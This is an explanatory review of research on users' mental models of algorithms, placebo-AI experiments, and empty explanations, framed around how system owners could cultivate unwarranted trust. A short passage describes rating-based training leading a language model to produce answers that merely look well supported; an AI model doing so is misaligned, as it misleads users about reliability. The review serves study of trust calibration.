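# Manipulating users' mental models of algorithms to gain unwarranted trust

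## Mental models of algorithms, and when trust in them is warranted

People who use an algorithm rarely see how it works. They form beliefs about it from experience, hearsay and what the screen shows them, and those beliefs affect how much they trust it. Researchers in human-computer interaction collect these beliefs mostly to make systems easier to understand, but someone could use the same knowledge to make a system look more dependable than it is.

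A person asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe together. The answer is fluent and exact, and she acts on it because she thinks the chatbot looked it up in a medical database. In fact, the language model behind the chatbot composed the answer piece by piece from patterns it learned in a huge body of text. Many chatbots can now search the web first, but they still compose their answers this way. The answer may well be right, but her reason for trusting it is wrong.

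Many people share her belief. The Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults in August 2025, and the essay *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reexamined their data. Some 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% picked the correct description, that it guesses which words should come next. Regular users did no better, at 44% and 27%. The essay suggests that the database belief leads people to trust chatbots too much. This is plausible, but the answers it reports are about how chatbots work, so they don't show whether the belief affects trust.

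### Mental models, folk theories, trust and reliance

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system behaves, which they use to predict what it will do. It only has to be good enough for the user to work out what would happen if they did something different, and it need not match how the system works internally. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can set without understanding the thermodynamic cycle.

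A folk theory is an informal and often partial belief about how an algorithm works. It can be false and still useful. The Quartz article *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* recounts Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home thermostats. Some people thought the thermostat switched the heat on and off to hold a temperature, which is close to the truth. Others thought it worked like a tap, with more heat flowing the further they turned it. This second group was wrong, but in some cases they used less energy.

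*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) gives the most common definition of trust, from the automation researchers Lee and See: a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Reliance is what people do with a system's output, and researchers measure it by whether people follow that output. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

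Unwarranted trust, or over-trust, is trust that the system's actual reliability or conduct does not justify. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) sets out a stricter condition from older research on automation, that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Suppose the chatbot is right about medicines 95% of the time, and the woman in the example trusts it to about that degree, but only because she believes it has a database that does not exist. If an update made the chatbot much worse, her trust would not change. Her trust matches the chatbot's accuracy only by coincidence, so it was never warranted under the causal condition.

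### What Facebook users believed about their feed

Much of what researchers know about folk theories of algorithms comes from social media. For the 2015 paper *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users from in or near Champaign, Illinois, about News Feed, the list of friends' posts that an algorithm selects for Facebook's home page. The researchers asked each person to imagine a friend sharing a public story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered anything. When they missed a post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too seldom.

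The researchers then showed participants the difference using FeedVis, a tool they had built. One column held every story that the person's friends had posted, and a second held only the stories that Facebook had shown. The length of the first column startled many of the people who had not known about the filter. Some of them had drawn wrong conclusions about their friends because they did not know stories were being hidden. Seven had assumed that the friends they never saw did not post. One had supposed that a friend with family troubles had closed her account. Others had read the silence as a sign of distance between them and the friend, which is where the paper's title comes from.

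Participants who knew about the filter used Facebook more actively than the rest. They posted, changed their feed settings, or ran a page or group. They had not been on Facebook longer, nor did they have more friends there. All seven who managed a page or group knew about the filter, probably because Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches.

Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with News Feed as before, and many felt more in control. Six were less satisfied, and one woman had quit Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The study had changed how people understood the algorithm but not the algorithm itself. Their new sense of control had some basis, since 21 of the 30 had begun to adjust their settings or change how they dealt with friends' posts. Still, Eslami and colleagues had no control group,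 relied on people's own reports of what they did, and studied only one algorithm.

They had also set aside the theories that participants came up with along the way. A second paper, in 2016, took these up. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* reports interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of their feed, and it sorts what they said into ten folk theories. Quartz lists them all:

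- Personal engagement: you see more of the people you interact with.
- Global popularity: posts with more likes and comments reach more people.
- Format: plain text travels further than photos or video.
- Narcissus: you see more of people who are like you.
- Original content: your own photo beats one you reshare.
- Control panel: your settings and the posts you hide decide what appears.
- Loud and quiet friends: those who post constantly crowd out the others.
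- Eye of Providence: Facebook is all-seeing and past understanding.
- Fresh blood: new friends get a boost.
- Randomness: the choice is a lottery.

People acted on these ideas. One participant would "like" a post and then hide it to avoid seeing too much of the same thing. But when asked to steer their feeds, participants used only the personal engagement and control panel theories, and eight of the 40 couldn't think of anything to try.

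An interface with "seams", or visible hints of what the automation is doing, was enough for users to develop theories quickly. This helps honest designers, but it also means that whoever chooses the hints influences the theories users form.

### When people can predict an algorithm

Researchers who conduct interviews like these record what people believe but seldom check whether the beliefs predict anything. Popowski and colleagues tested this with 1,250 people recruited online and 25 different rules for ranking a feed of political posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one rule, with some of its highest-ranked posts at the top and some of its lowest at the bottom, but wasn't told the rule. After practice questions with feedback, participants had to pick which of two new posts the rule would rank higher. Guessing would score 50%.

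The theory under test was that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions at once. Its underlying concept must be *available*, which means that it comes to mind easily: the number of likes does, the proportion of commas does not. It must be *compact*, so that a single idea covers it. And it must be *aligned*, in the sense that the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. (A ranking by how funny posts are would fail here for anyone with a different sense of humour from the people who labelled the training data.)

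Participants averaged 85% on the rules that met all three conditions and 54% on the rest. Even on the hardest rule in the first group, they scored 79.6%, higher than the 61.6% they scored on the easiest rule in the second. A rule's internal complexity hardly seemed to matter. People did well on a toxicity score from a deep learning model and badly on a simple count of first-person pronouns.

About 8% of participants, though, scored 80% or more with a mental model that had little or nothing to do with the real rule, because they had found something that happened to correlate with it. One participant put whichever post had fewer words on top and got 87% right, when the real rule in her case was a ratio calculated from likes, retweets and views.

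People who were wrong tended to make similar mistakes. When the ranking did not depend on engagement (likes, replies, views and so on), 44% of participants still believed that it did. Others added another factor each time a prediction failed, and ended up with a loose collection of factors and no account of how they combined. Such a theory is hard to disprove, and Popowski and colleagues think this is why some people were too confident in theirs, although many others freely admitted that they had no idea.

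The experiment took about 20 minutes, its rules never changed, and few of those rules resemble the algorithms that platforms run. It tested prediction, not trust. Predicting what an algorithm usually does is also a different skill from noticing when it has gone wrong, which often requires some knowledge of how it works internally.

### Explanations after the fact

Many models are black boxes, whose inner workings the user cannot see or follow. A common remedy is a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output produced afterwards, often by a separate method. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) describes the usual approach of training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to approximate the original, then showing people the simpler one. An explanation may be global, covering the model's overall logic, or local, covering one decision.

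Suppose a bank's black box rejects Daniel's loan application. A simple model used to explain the decision attributes it to his debt payments, which exceed 40% of his income. The bank runs both models on 1,000 old applications, and they agree on 950. An explanation's *fidelity* is how often it predicts the same outputs as the model it explains, which here is 95%.

Now suppose that the black box does not use debt at all. It goes by postcode, and in this city the people in certain postcodes also carry more debt. The two models still agree on 950 cases out of 1,000. But the explanation has almost no *faithfulness*, which is how well it reflects what actually produced the output. Daniel wants to know what Ma gives as a typical question, how a declined applicant could get approved. He pays off his debts, applies again from the same address, and the bank turns him down again. He is in the position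 of the participant who counted words: right about most cases and wrong about the cause. (A placebic explanation, with the form of a reason but no information in it, does not even offer a prediction to check.)

Daniel is unlikely to test what the bank tells him. People have limited time, attention and knowledge, so they use mental shortcuts. *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* (Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026) argues that these shortcuts can make an AI system seem more or less trustworthy than it is. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound judgement, often caused by such a shortcut. Researchers have documented over 180 cognitive biases, and four matter most here.

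- Anchoring is the habit of giving too much weight to the first information one meets. A user who gets three good answers on the first day goes on rating the chatbot highly after it starts to slip.
- Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that fits what they already believe, and to read it that way. Someone convinced that Facebook buries photos remembers every photo that flopped.
- Deference to authority, or authority bias, is the readiness to go along with a source that seems confident or expert. A patient accepts a dose because the chatbot's answer reads like a textbook.
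- The illusion of understanding is the feeling of grasping a system better than one does. Daniel reads one sentence about debt and thinks he knows how the bank decides.

An explanation can strengthen this last illusion simply by being present. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence without weighing the content of each one. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

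### Why more trust is neither good nor bad in itself

That result is awkward for anyone who treats higher trust as success. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user can follow each answer or choose the opposite. At first she follows 70 answers, of which 60 are correct and 10 are wrong. She also rejects the other 10 wrong answers, so she makes 70 right decisions. Then the system's owner adds a friendly explanation to each answer, her trust goes up, and she follows ten more. She now makes 80 right decisions if those ten answers are all correct, but only 60 if they are all wrong.

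| | Correct answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Total followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| All ten extra are correct | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| All ten extra are wrong | 60 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Eight correct, two wrong | 68 | 12 | 80 | 76 |

A trust questionnaire or a count of how often she agreed with the system could give the same result for all three versions of "after". Raees and Papangelis therefore split reliance by whether the advice was correct. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice and act accordingly. Their review found only 22 studies since 2018 that met its criteria and measured this objectively. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise defines the goal as reliance that matches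 the system's actual capability in each situation, rather than higher reliance on average.

In the bottom row, the explanation made her more likely to follow the system whether it was right or wrong. Her judgement did not improve, but her overall score still rose from 70 to 76 because the system is right most of the time. She also accepted two more of its errors. When a system is fairly accurate, a purely persuasive explanation can therefore look helpful if the researcher reports only the overall score, even though it does harm in the cases where the system fails.

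Users can also trust an algorithm more than its reliability warrants without being manipulated. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the growing gap between actual and warranted reliance "calibration debt". In its account, reliance rises after a run of satisfactory answers, and severe failures may be too rare to lower it again.

### Who could exploit this

The system's owner is best placed to manipulate users' mental models, because it decides what the interface shows. Standard design advice, as Popowski and colleagues summarise it, tells owners to choose the mental model they want users to have and convey it through the design. Popowski and colleagues add that the way a system presents its output can change users' mental models regardless of how the system works. An owner can follow this advice honestly or use it to make the system look better than it is. *The Siren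 Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of dark patterns in chatbots (designs that steer users against their own interests), found that people's folk theories affect whether they notice these patterns and how susceptible they are to them. The theories also affect whether people blame the model, its designers or themselves, and a company faces little pressure from users who blame themselves.

An outsider might tamper with what users see without controlling the system, for instance by planting a false page that an AI search tool cites. Users then extend their trust in the tool to the page. Of these cases, this is the closest to social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people instead of breaking the technology.

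Training can also produce a language model that users trust more than they should, without anyone intending it. Developers often train these models on people's ratings, which makes the kinds of answer that raters approve of more common. If raters approve of answers that look well supported, and cannot easily check the support, training will favour such answers whether or not they are well supported. Raters' mistaken ideas about what a reliable answer looks like are enough to cause this.

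## What users are told before they start: expectations and first impressions

An owner can influence how users picture a system before they use it by describing it to them. Researchers in human-computer interaction test the effect of the description alone with a method borrowed from medicine, where patients who take a sugar pill often feel better because they expect to (the placebo effect). The researchers tell people that an AI is helping them, provide no AI, and measure what changes.

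### Word puzzles with an imaginary helper

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, ran two online experiments in which participants unscrambled letters to make English words, with 45 seconds for each. The first experiment had 369 participants, and the researchers analysed data from 255 of them. They told one group that it would get no help, and a second that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told a third group that an AI would watch them through their webcam, work out how stressed they were, and choose puzzles to suit. In fact, everyone solved the same 20 puzzles in random order.

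People who thought the puzzles responded to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without help, and afterwards they also rated their own performance higher. The webcam story, which sounds more impressive, had no clear effect on either rating. Neither story helped people solve more puzzles. On average, the group with the story about mistakes solved 71%, the webcam group 68% and the group without help 71%.

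The participants who were told that the puzzles adapted to their mistakes could have caught the deception, since they knew what to watch for, but mostly they didn't. On a scale from 5 to 35, they rated how well the puzzles had adapted to their performance at 23.5 on average, compared with 17.4 in the group without help. Kosch and colleagues suggest that this was confirmation bias, and that participants took an easy puzzle that happened to follow a mistake as proof of adaptation.

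In the second experiment, 100 people took part and 75 remained in the analysis. Each did 40 puzzles with the webcam "AI" and 40 without it, and half of them started with the AI. This time the webcam story raised expectations. People expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they solved a little over 24 in both rounds. Their forecast was about right for the AI round and too low for the other, so they gave the AI credit for about three puzzles that they would have solved anyway.

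Trying the system made people less confident. Their ratings fell by more than a point on a seven-point scale once they had done the puzzles, but the drop was about the same for both rounds, so they still rated the AI round higher.

One result hinted that belief might improve performance. The more a person expected the AI to help, the better they did with it relative to the other round (a correlation of 0.28). Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for a real effect. But practice could produce the same pattern, because anyone who had the AI round second had already solved 40 puzzles when they made their forecast. The researchers also dropped about a fifth of participants in each experiment for failing questions about the instructions, so the results apply to people who read descriptions carefully, and many users of real products don't.

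### Warning people that the AI is bad

*AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023; presented in 2024) tested whether a negative description of an AI lowers people's expectations. The study, run at Aalto University in Finland, analysed data from 64 people. They saw a letter flash for a twentieth of a second, then pressed a key to say which of two letters it had been. Participants wore electrodes and read that an AI would use the readings to adjust the pace of the task. About half read that the AI had improved people's performance and reduced their stress. The others read that it had made both worse and was unreliable. Everyone did 200 trials with the AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive", but again there was no AI in either condition.

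The bad description did not detectably lower expectations. People's estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They did slightly better when they thought the AI was on, responding in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% of answers right instead of 89.4%. That is one or two extra correct answers in 200, compared with the 13 or so they had credited to the AI. Practice made a bigger difference to speed, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

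The gain is small but interesting, because people who hurry usually make more mistakes, and these people were both faster and more accurate. Kloft and colleagues fitted a standard model of quick decisions, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. With the AI supposedly on, people gathered evidence faster and also waited for slightly more of it. The researchers think the participants may have felt more confident. However, the gain did not depend on whether people said afterwards that they had believed in the AI. Ten of the 64 had not, and another 27 had been partly suspicious. A placebo is supposed to work through belief, so perhaps some people tried harder when the screen showed that the AI was active.

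A second, online study looked only at expectations. All 90 people in the analysis read the bad description and then answered questions about it. One group could continue even if they answered incorrectly, and they expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI than without it. The other group had to answer correctly before continuing. They expected fewer than three more correct answers with the AI, which is statistically indistinguishable from none, but they still expected it to make them faster. One participant reasoned that AI models improve performance, so this one would too, despite having just read the opposite.

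The paper's full title describes the placebo effect as "robust to negative descriptions", which overstates the result for participants who had to take in the warning. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's news item, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, also overstates the result, since the boost in speed was about 1% and nobody in the online study did the task. The finding about expectations is more solid. People already expect a lot from anything called AI, so a seller may not need to make false claims about a particular product, and small print will probably not lower those expectations.

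### The same test with a computer mouse

Some companies sell "AI" computer mice whose only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. Marketing that overstates a product's AI is known as AI washing. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse in three rounds. They believed that the mouse had no AI in one round, that an AI was predicting their movements in another, and that an AI was reading signals from their bodies in a third.

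Expected performance rose from 3.6 on a seven-point scale without AI to 5.6 with either version. Nothing else changed reliably, including ratings of workload and usability. A combined measure of speed and accuracy stayed between 5.5 and 5.6 bits per second, and people missed 8 or 9% of the targets in every round. But in interviews, participants called the mouse with predictive AI "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a trick.

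This is evidence against a real performance effect, but it is not conclusive. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a gain as small as the one at Aalto. The earlier findings they review are also mixed. According to its title, one 2025 study found that the effect of sham feed settings is not always strong.

Two experiments that these papers cite come closer to measuring what people do. Leffrang and Mueller (2023) found that labeling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. Villa and colleagues found that people with high expectations of a sham AI took greater risks. If that result holds up, it matters more than a difference of a few milliseconds, because people who take bigger risks while counting on help that doesn't exist can end up worse off.

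### Beliefs about a chatbot's motives

A chatbot responds to what people write, so their beliefs about it might change the conversation itself. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. Their 310 participants talked to a mental health support chatbot for about half an hour and considered whether to recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, some read that it had no motives, some that it cared about them, and some that it would try to manipulate them. About half of each group got a chatbot built on GPT-3, a 2020 language model. The rest got a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules.

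People were more likely to accept a description of a chatbot as caring than as manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. In the neutral group, 79% believed that it had no motives.

The descriptions also affected reported trust. People who had read that the GPT-3 chatbot was caring rated its trustworthiness at 5.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.6 among those who had read that it had no motives and 3.8 among those who expected manipulation. The first group also thought it gave better mental health advice. The description made no difference with ELIZA, which all three groups rated at about 2. Most people found that ELIZA repeated itself and often made no sense. A description seems to affect trust only when the system is good enough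 to leave some room for interpretation.

MIT News also reports a feedback loop, in which people who believed the chatbot was caring wrote more warmly and got warmer replies, while those who thought it manipulative wrote less warmly and got less warm replies. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the supplementary data sort conversations by the motive people saw in the chatbot afterward, not by the description they had read beforehand. An unpleasant conversation could have convinced someone that the chatbot was manipulative, rather than resulted from that belief. The downward trend in tone with GPT-3 appears in both users' messages and the chatbot's replies, on two measures, but the upward trend is significant only for the replies, and on only one measure.

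Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that someone could use such descriptions to deceive people about an AI's motives or abilities. Their experiment shows that this could influence how people rate a chatbot, but it did not test whether anyone would follow the chatbot's advice, good or bad.

### False predictions about oneself

People will also believe claims attributed to an AI when no AI produced them. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. Participants then read predictions about their own future investing, which the researchers had made up but attributed to an AI, to astrology and to personality psychology. Half the participants received favourable predictions and half received unfavourable ones.

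In the study's statistical model, favourable AI predictions had a baseline validity rating of 5.1 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 lower than favourable ones, whatever the source, so whether a prediction was favourable affected ratings more than whether it came from AI or astrology. People rated the predictions as less reliable and useful than valid, but slightly more personal, although nothing about them was personal.

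People who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI ones too, as did people with more paranormal beliefs or a better opinion of AI. Analytic thinkers were not reliably less likely to believe the predictions. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition". The correlation between belief in astrology and belief in AI may also arise partly because some people give high ratings to whatever a researcher shows them. The study measured only belief. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis based on the same participants, proposes a future experiment to test whether such predictions change people's investment decisions.

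### Early successes and early failures

Once people start using a system, they can judge it by its results as well as its description, and the first few results can anchor their view of it. Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested this in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), using an AI tool that searched cooking videos for particular actions and objects. Students used the tool to check whether a kitchen's staff were following rules, such as a limit on the number of days they could use pineapple. Four of the rules concerned things the tool recognised well and four concerned things it recognised badly. All 110 students in the analysis worked through the same rules, but some began with the tool's strengths and others with its weaknesses.

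People who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about whether the staff had followed the rules than people who saw its weaknesses first. But those who saw weaknesses first underestimated how accurate the tool was on the things it did well, and were less sure of their estimates. The effects were modest, and the order accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that early successes led to over-reliance. This is likely, but they inferred it from the mistakes and from people's own reports of how much they used the tool's explanations. They did not count how often people accepted a wrong result. Tiredness might also have contributed, because the students who saw the tool's strengths first reached the hardest rules last.

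Explanations did not remove the bias. Half the students could see which parts of a video the tool had used and its confidence level, but they made about as many mistakes as the other half. They were more confident when predicting the tool's output on new examples, yet both groups were right about 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%).

An earlier experiment suggests that a good first impression need not last. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people an often-wrong simulated system for identifying insects and similar animals. First impressions affected later trust only among participants who knew the subject. Those who saw errors early lost trust over time and were reluctant to use the system again. Those who saw successes early adjusted their trust as the errors came in, but remained more willing to use it. These participants could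 recognise a wrong answer on sight. In the kitchen task, people had to watch the videos to find errors, and clips that the tool had failed to find were especially easy to miss.

Nourani and colleagues advise designers to plan what new users see, showing mostly the system's strengths and occasionally an error with an explanation. A salesperson who wanted unwarranted trust could also control what users see and in what order, but leave out the errors.

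The experiments so far measured different things, and few of them measured reliance.

| Study | What differed | Expectation | Reported trust or belief | Reliance | Users' performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | Belief in an AI helper | Rose | Rated own performance higher with the AI | Not measured | No change |
| Kloft and colleagues, lab study | AI "active" or "inactive" | Higher with AI, even after a bad description | Credited the AI with extra correct answers | Not measured | Very small gain |
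| von Felten and colleagues | AI label on a mouse | Rose | No reliable change in usability ratings | Not measured | No change |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Stated motive of a chatbot | Not measured | Moved with GPT-3, not with ELIZA | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues | Source and tone of false predictions | Not measured | Moved with both | Not measured | Not measured |
| Nourani and colleagues | Strengths or weaknesses first | Not measured | Weaknesses first: underestimated the tool's strengths | Inferred, not counted | More mistakes when strengths came first |
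| Nourani, King and Ragan | Early errors or early successes | Not measured | Early errors lowered experts' trust | Only stated willingness to use | Not measured |

### Whether the effect survives repeated use

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured reliance directly and over several uses. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and gave new answers. The questions were hard, and students in a trial run got only 47% right when choosing between two options. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. Before the final question, it had argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with others.

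When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted quickly, going along with a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they could not tell the two apart. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, and the researchers count the two as equally persuasive.

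Reliance also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. This fits the high expectations that Kloft and colleagues found. In the last of the four experiments, where everyone got feedback, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

However, five short conversations can't show the effects of long use, and none of these studies followed anyone for weeks. The session at Aalto lasted about 70 minutes, and MIT News reports only that the researchers want to run a longer study of the chatbot. On present evidence, unwarranted trust can fade within a few uses if people promptly find out when the system is wrong. There is no evidence yet that experience corrects it without such feedback. People who ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together seldom get that feedback unless the answer was wrong and they fall ill.

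## Explanations and settings with no content

A false description of a system, as in the experiments with sham AI assistance, contains a claim that someone could check, while a placebic explanation gives an empty reason with no claim to check. Similarly, a slider that only shuffles a feed looks like a control but gives the user none. Both cost almost nothing to add to an app, so if they raised trust as much as real explanations and working controls do, a company would have little reason to build the real ones.

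### The photocopier experiment

Most claims about empty reasons go back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Its best-known experiment took place at a library photocopier at the City University of New York. When someone was about to put money in the machine, an experimenter asked to use it first. Some of the 120 people heard only this request, while others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. The rest heard an empty reason: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" This reason adds nothing to the request, since anyone who asks to use a photocopier has to make copies.

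The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The researchers counted the favour as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and large if the other person had fewer.

| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Empty | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
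| Real | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, though it should have worked no better than none if people had been weighing it. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which they agree to a small favour when given a reason, without attending to what the reason is. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference, and the researchers thought that the extra inconvenience had made people start to listen. The real reason seemed to help with large favours, but the difference was not statistically significant.

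If people follow scripts, the form of message that works should depend on what they are used to. Langer and colleagues tested this by mailing a pointless questionnaire to 40 Manhattan doctors and 40 people picked at random from the phone book. Some covering letters had a form that the researchers considered normal, either a signed request or an unsigned instruction. The others were unsigned requests or signed instructions. Doctors returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with normal letters and 32% of the rest. People from the phone book showed the opposite pattern, returning 20% of those with normal letters and 37% of the rest. The researchers then suggested that this second group was used to a different kind of letter, such as signed orders from an employer. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because either result would fit it.

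### Doubts about the photocopier result

The groups at the photocopier were small. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculated how uncertain the results are in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. For small favours, the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 14. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and researchers usually want an effect to be at least two standard errors from zero, which this one only just is. For small and large favours combined, the gain was 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The claim that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones is also uncertain, because the difference was 33 points with a standard error of 19.

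*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three more copying-machine studies, with 220 people in total. In the first, people were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. The second and third studies did not replicate the original result. Gelman calls Folkes's work only a partial replication because it used different conditions and wording, and he found no exact repeat of the original experiment.

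Langer and colleagues replied that Folkes's results gave them no reason to change their position that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". As Gelman points out, this is a much weaker message than most readers took from the 1978 paper. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, for instance, wrote that people had accepted almost any statement with the general form of an explanation, although half of those who heard the empty reason refused, including about three quarters of those asked for a large favour.

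The photocopier experiment is also an odd model for software. Refusing a stranger in person is awkward, and an extra clause may make a request sound more polite whatever its content. Users can ignore an app's recommendation without worrying about being rude.

### An app that recommended salad

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of whether the effect carries over to software, in which 30 people in Munich used a mock-up of a nutrition app. Participants planned a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. She liked salad least of all foods and preferred to eat something else as long as this didn't affect her weight loss too much. For each meal, the app recommended one dish and offered two alternatives. For lunch, it recommended a salad.

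Ten people used the app without explanations. Another ten saw real explanations, which described how the algorithm supposedly used the mother's details and how certain it was of each recommendation. The last ten saw empty explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, and all ten gave the mother's dislike of it as their reason. In each of the other two groups, four out of ten chose it. Both of these groups also gave the app higher ratings for trust on most questions. Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable, as did nine of the ten given real ones. This looks like the illusion of understanding, and it occurred in people who all had a background in IT. On the most direct question, six of the ten people given real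 explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with three of the ten given empty ones.

Groups of ten people are too small to show much. Suppose explanations had no effect, and four of the 20 people who saw no explanations or empty ones would have chosen the salad anyway. Random assignment would still put all four in the same group about 9% of the time. The matching results for empty and real explanations are even less informative. A result of four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, so one kind of explanation could be much more persuasive than the other without this study detecting it. Eiband and colleagues reported only medians and counts because the groups were so small.

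A larger sample would not fix another problem with the test. The empty explanations also promised a better result, and people without explanations never saw that promise. According to the text shown with the meals, the user would get the best result from the recommended dish, and the empty reason given was that the algorithm had calculated it. The promise was relevant to the decision, since the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it meant losing too much progress. The four people in the group with empty explanations who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. A better test would have shown everyone the promise and only some people the empty reason.

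Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones, as well as with no explanation. Without the empty ones, a researcher who finds that an explanation raised trust can't tell whether people responded to its content.

### When people can judge the explanation

Some explanations lower trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students reviewed the output of a simulated program that labelled photos as cats or dogs. The program was right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others. One group saw red boxes over the parts of each photo that the program had supposedly used, such as the animal's eyes, ears and paws. A second group saw boxes over the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and a third saw no boxes. After 40 photos, the students predicted whether the program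 would label each of 50 new ones correctly, and then estimated its overall accuracy.

Students who saw the odd boxes predicted more mistakes than either of the other groups, although the program's actual accuracy did not depend on the boxes. When asked directly, they also gave low estimates of its accuracy, but these were reliably lower only than the estimates from the group that saw no boxes. Students who saw the sensible boxes did not think better of the program than those who saw none.

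This need not conflict with the result from the nutrition app. A box over a patch of grass gives people a reason to doubt the program, because it suggests that the program is using the wrong part of the image. An empty sentence about "the algorithm" gives them nothing to object to. As Nourani and colleagues note, the odd boxes could even be the accurate ones, since a real model might well tell cats from dogs by the background. This creates a bad incentive for the owner of such a model, because an honest explanation that looks strange could lose the owner more trust than a bland one or no explanation at all.

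Empty explanations are also of little use to people trying to learn something. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone did ten practice cases and saw the best answer after each. One group also received useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another group received empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money in the long run, which was clear from the answer. The third group received none. All three groups then did ten more cases without explanations, with a bonus for accuracy.

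In the test, people's answers were off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after empty ones and 2.9 after none. Useful explanations were clearly better than empty ones, which were no better than none. People given useful explanations also earned larger bonuses than people given none, although the difference in average error between those two groups was not significant.

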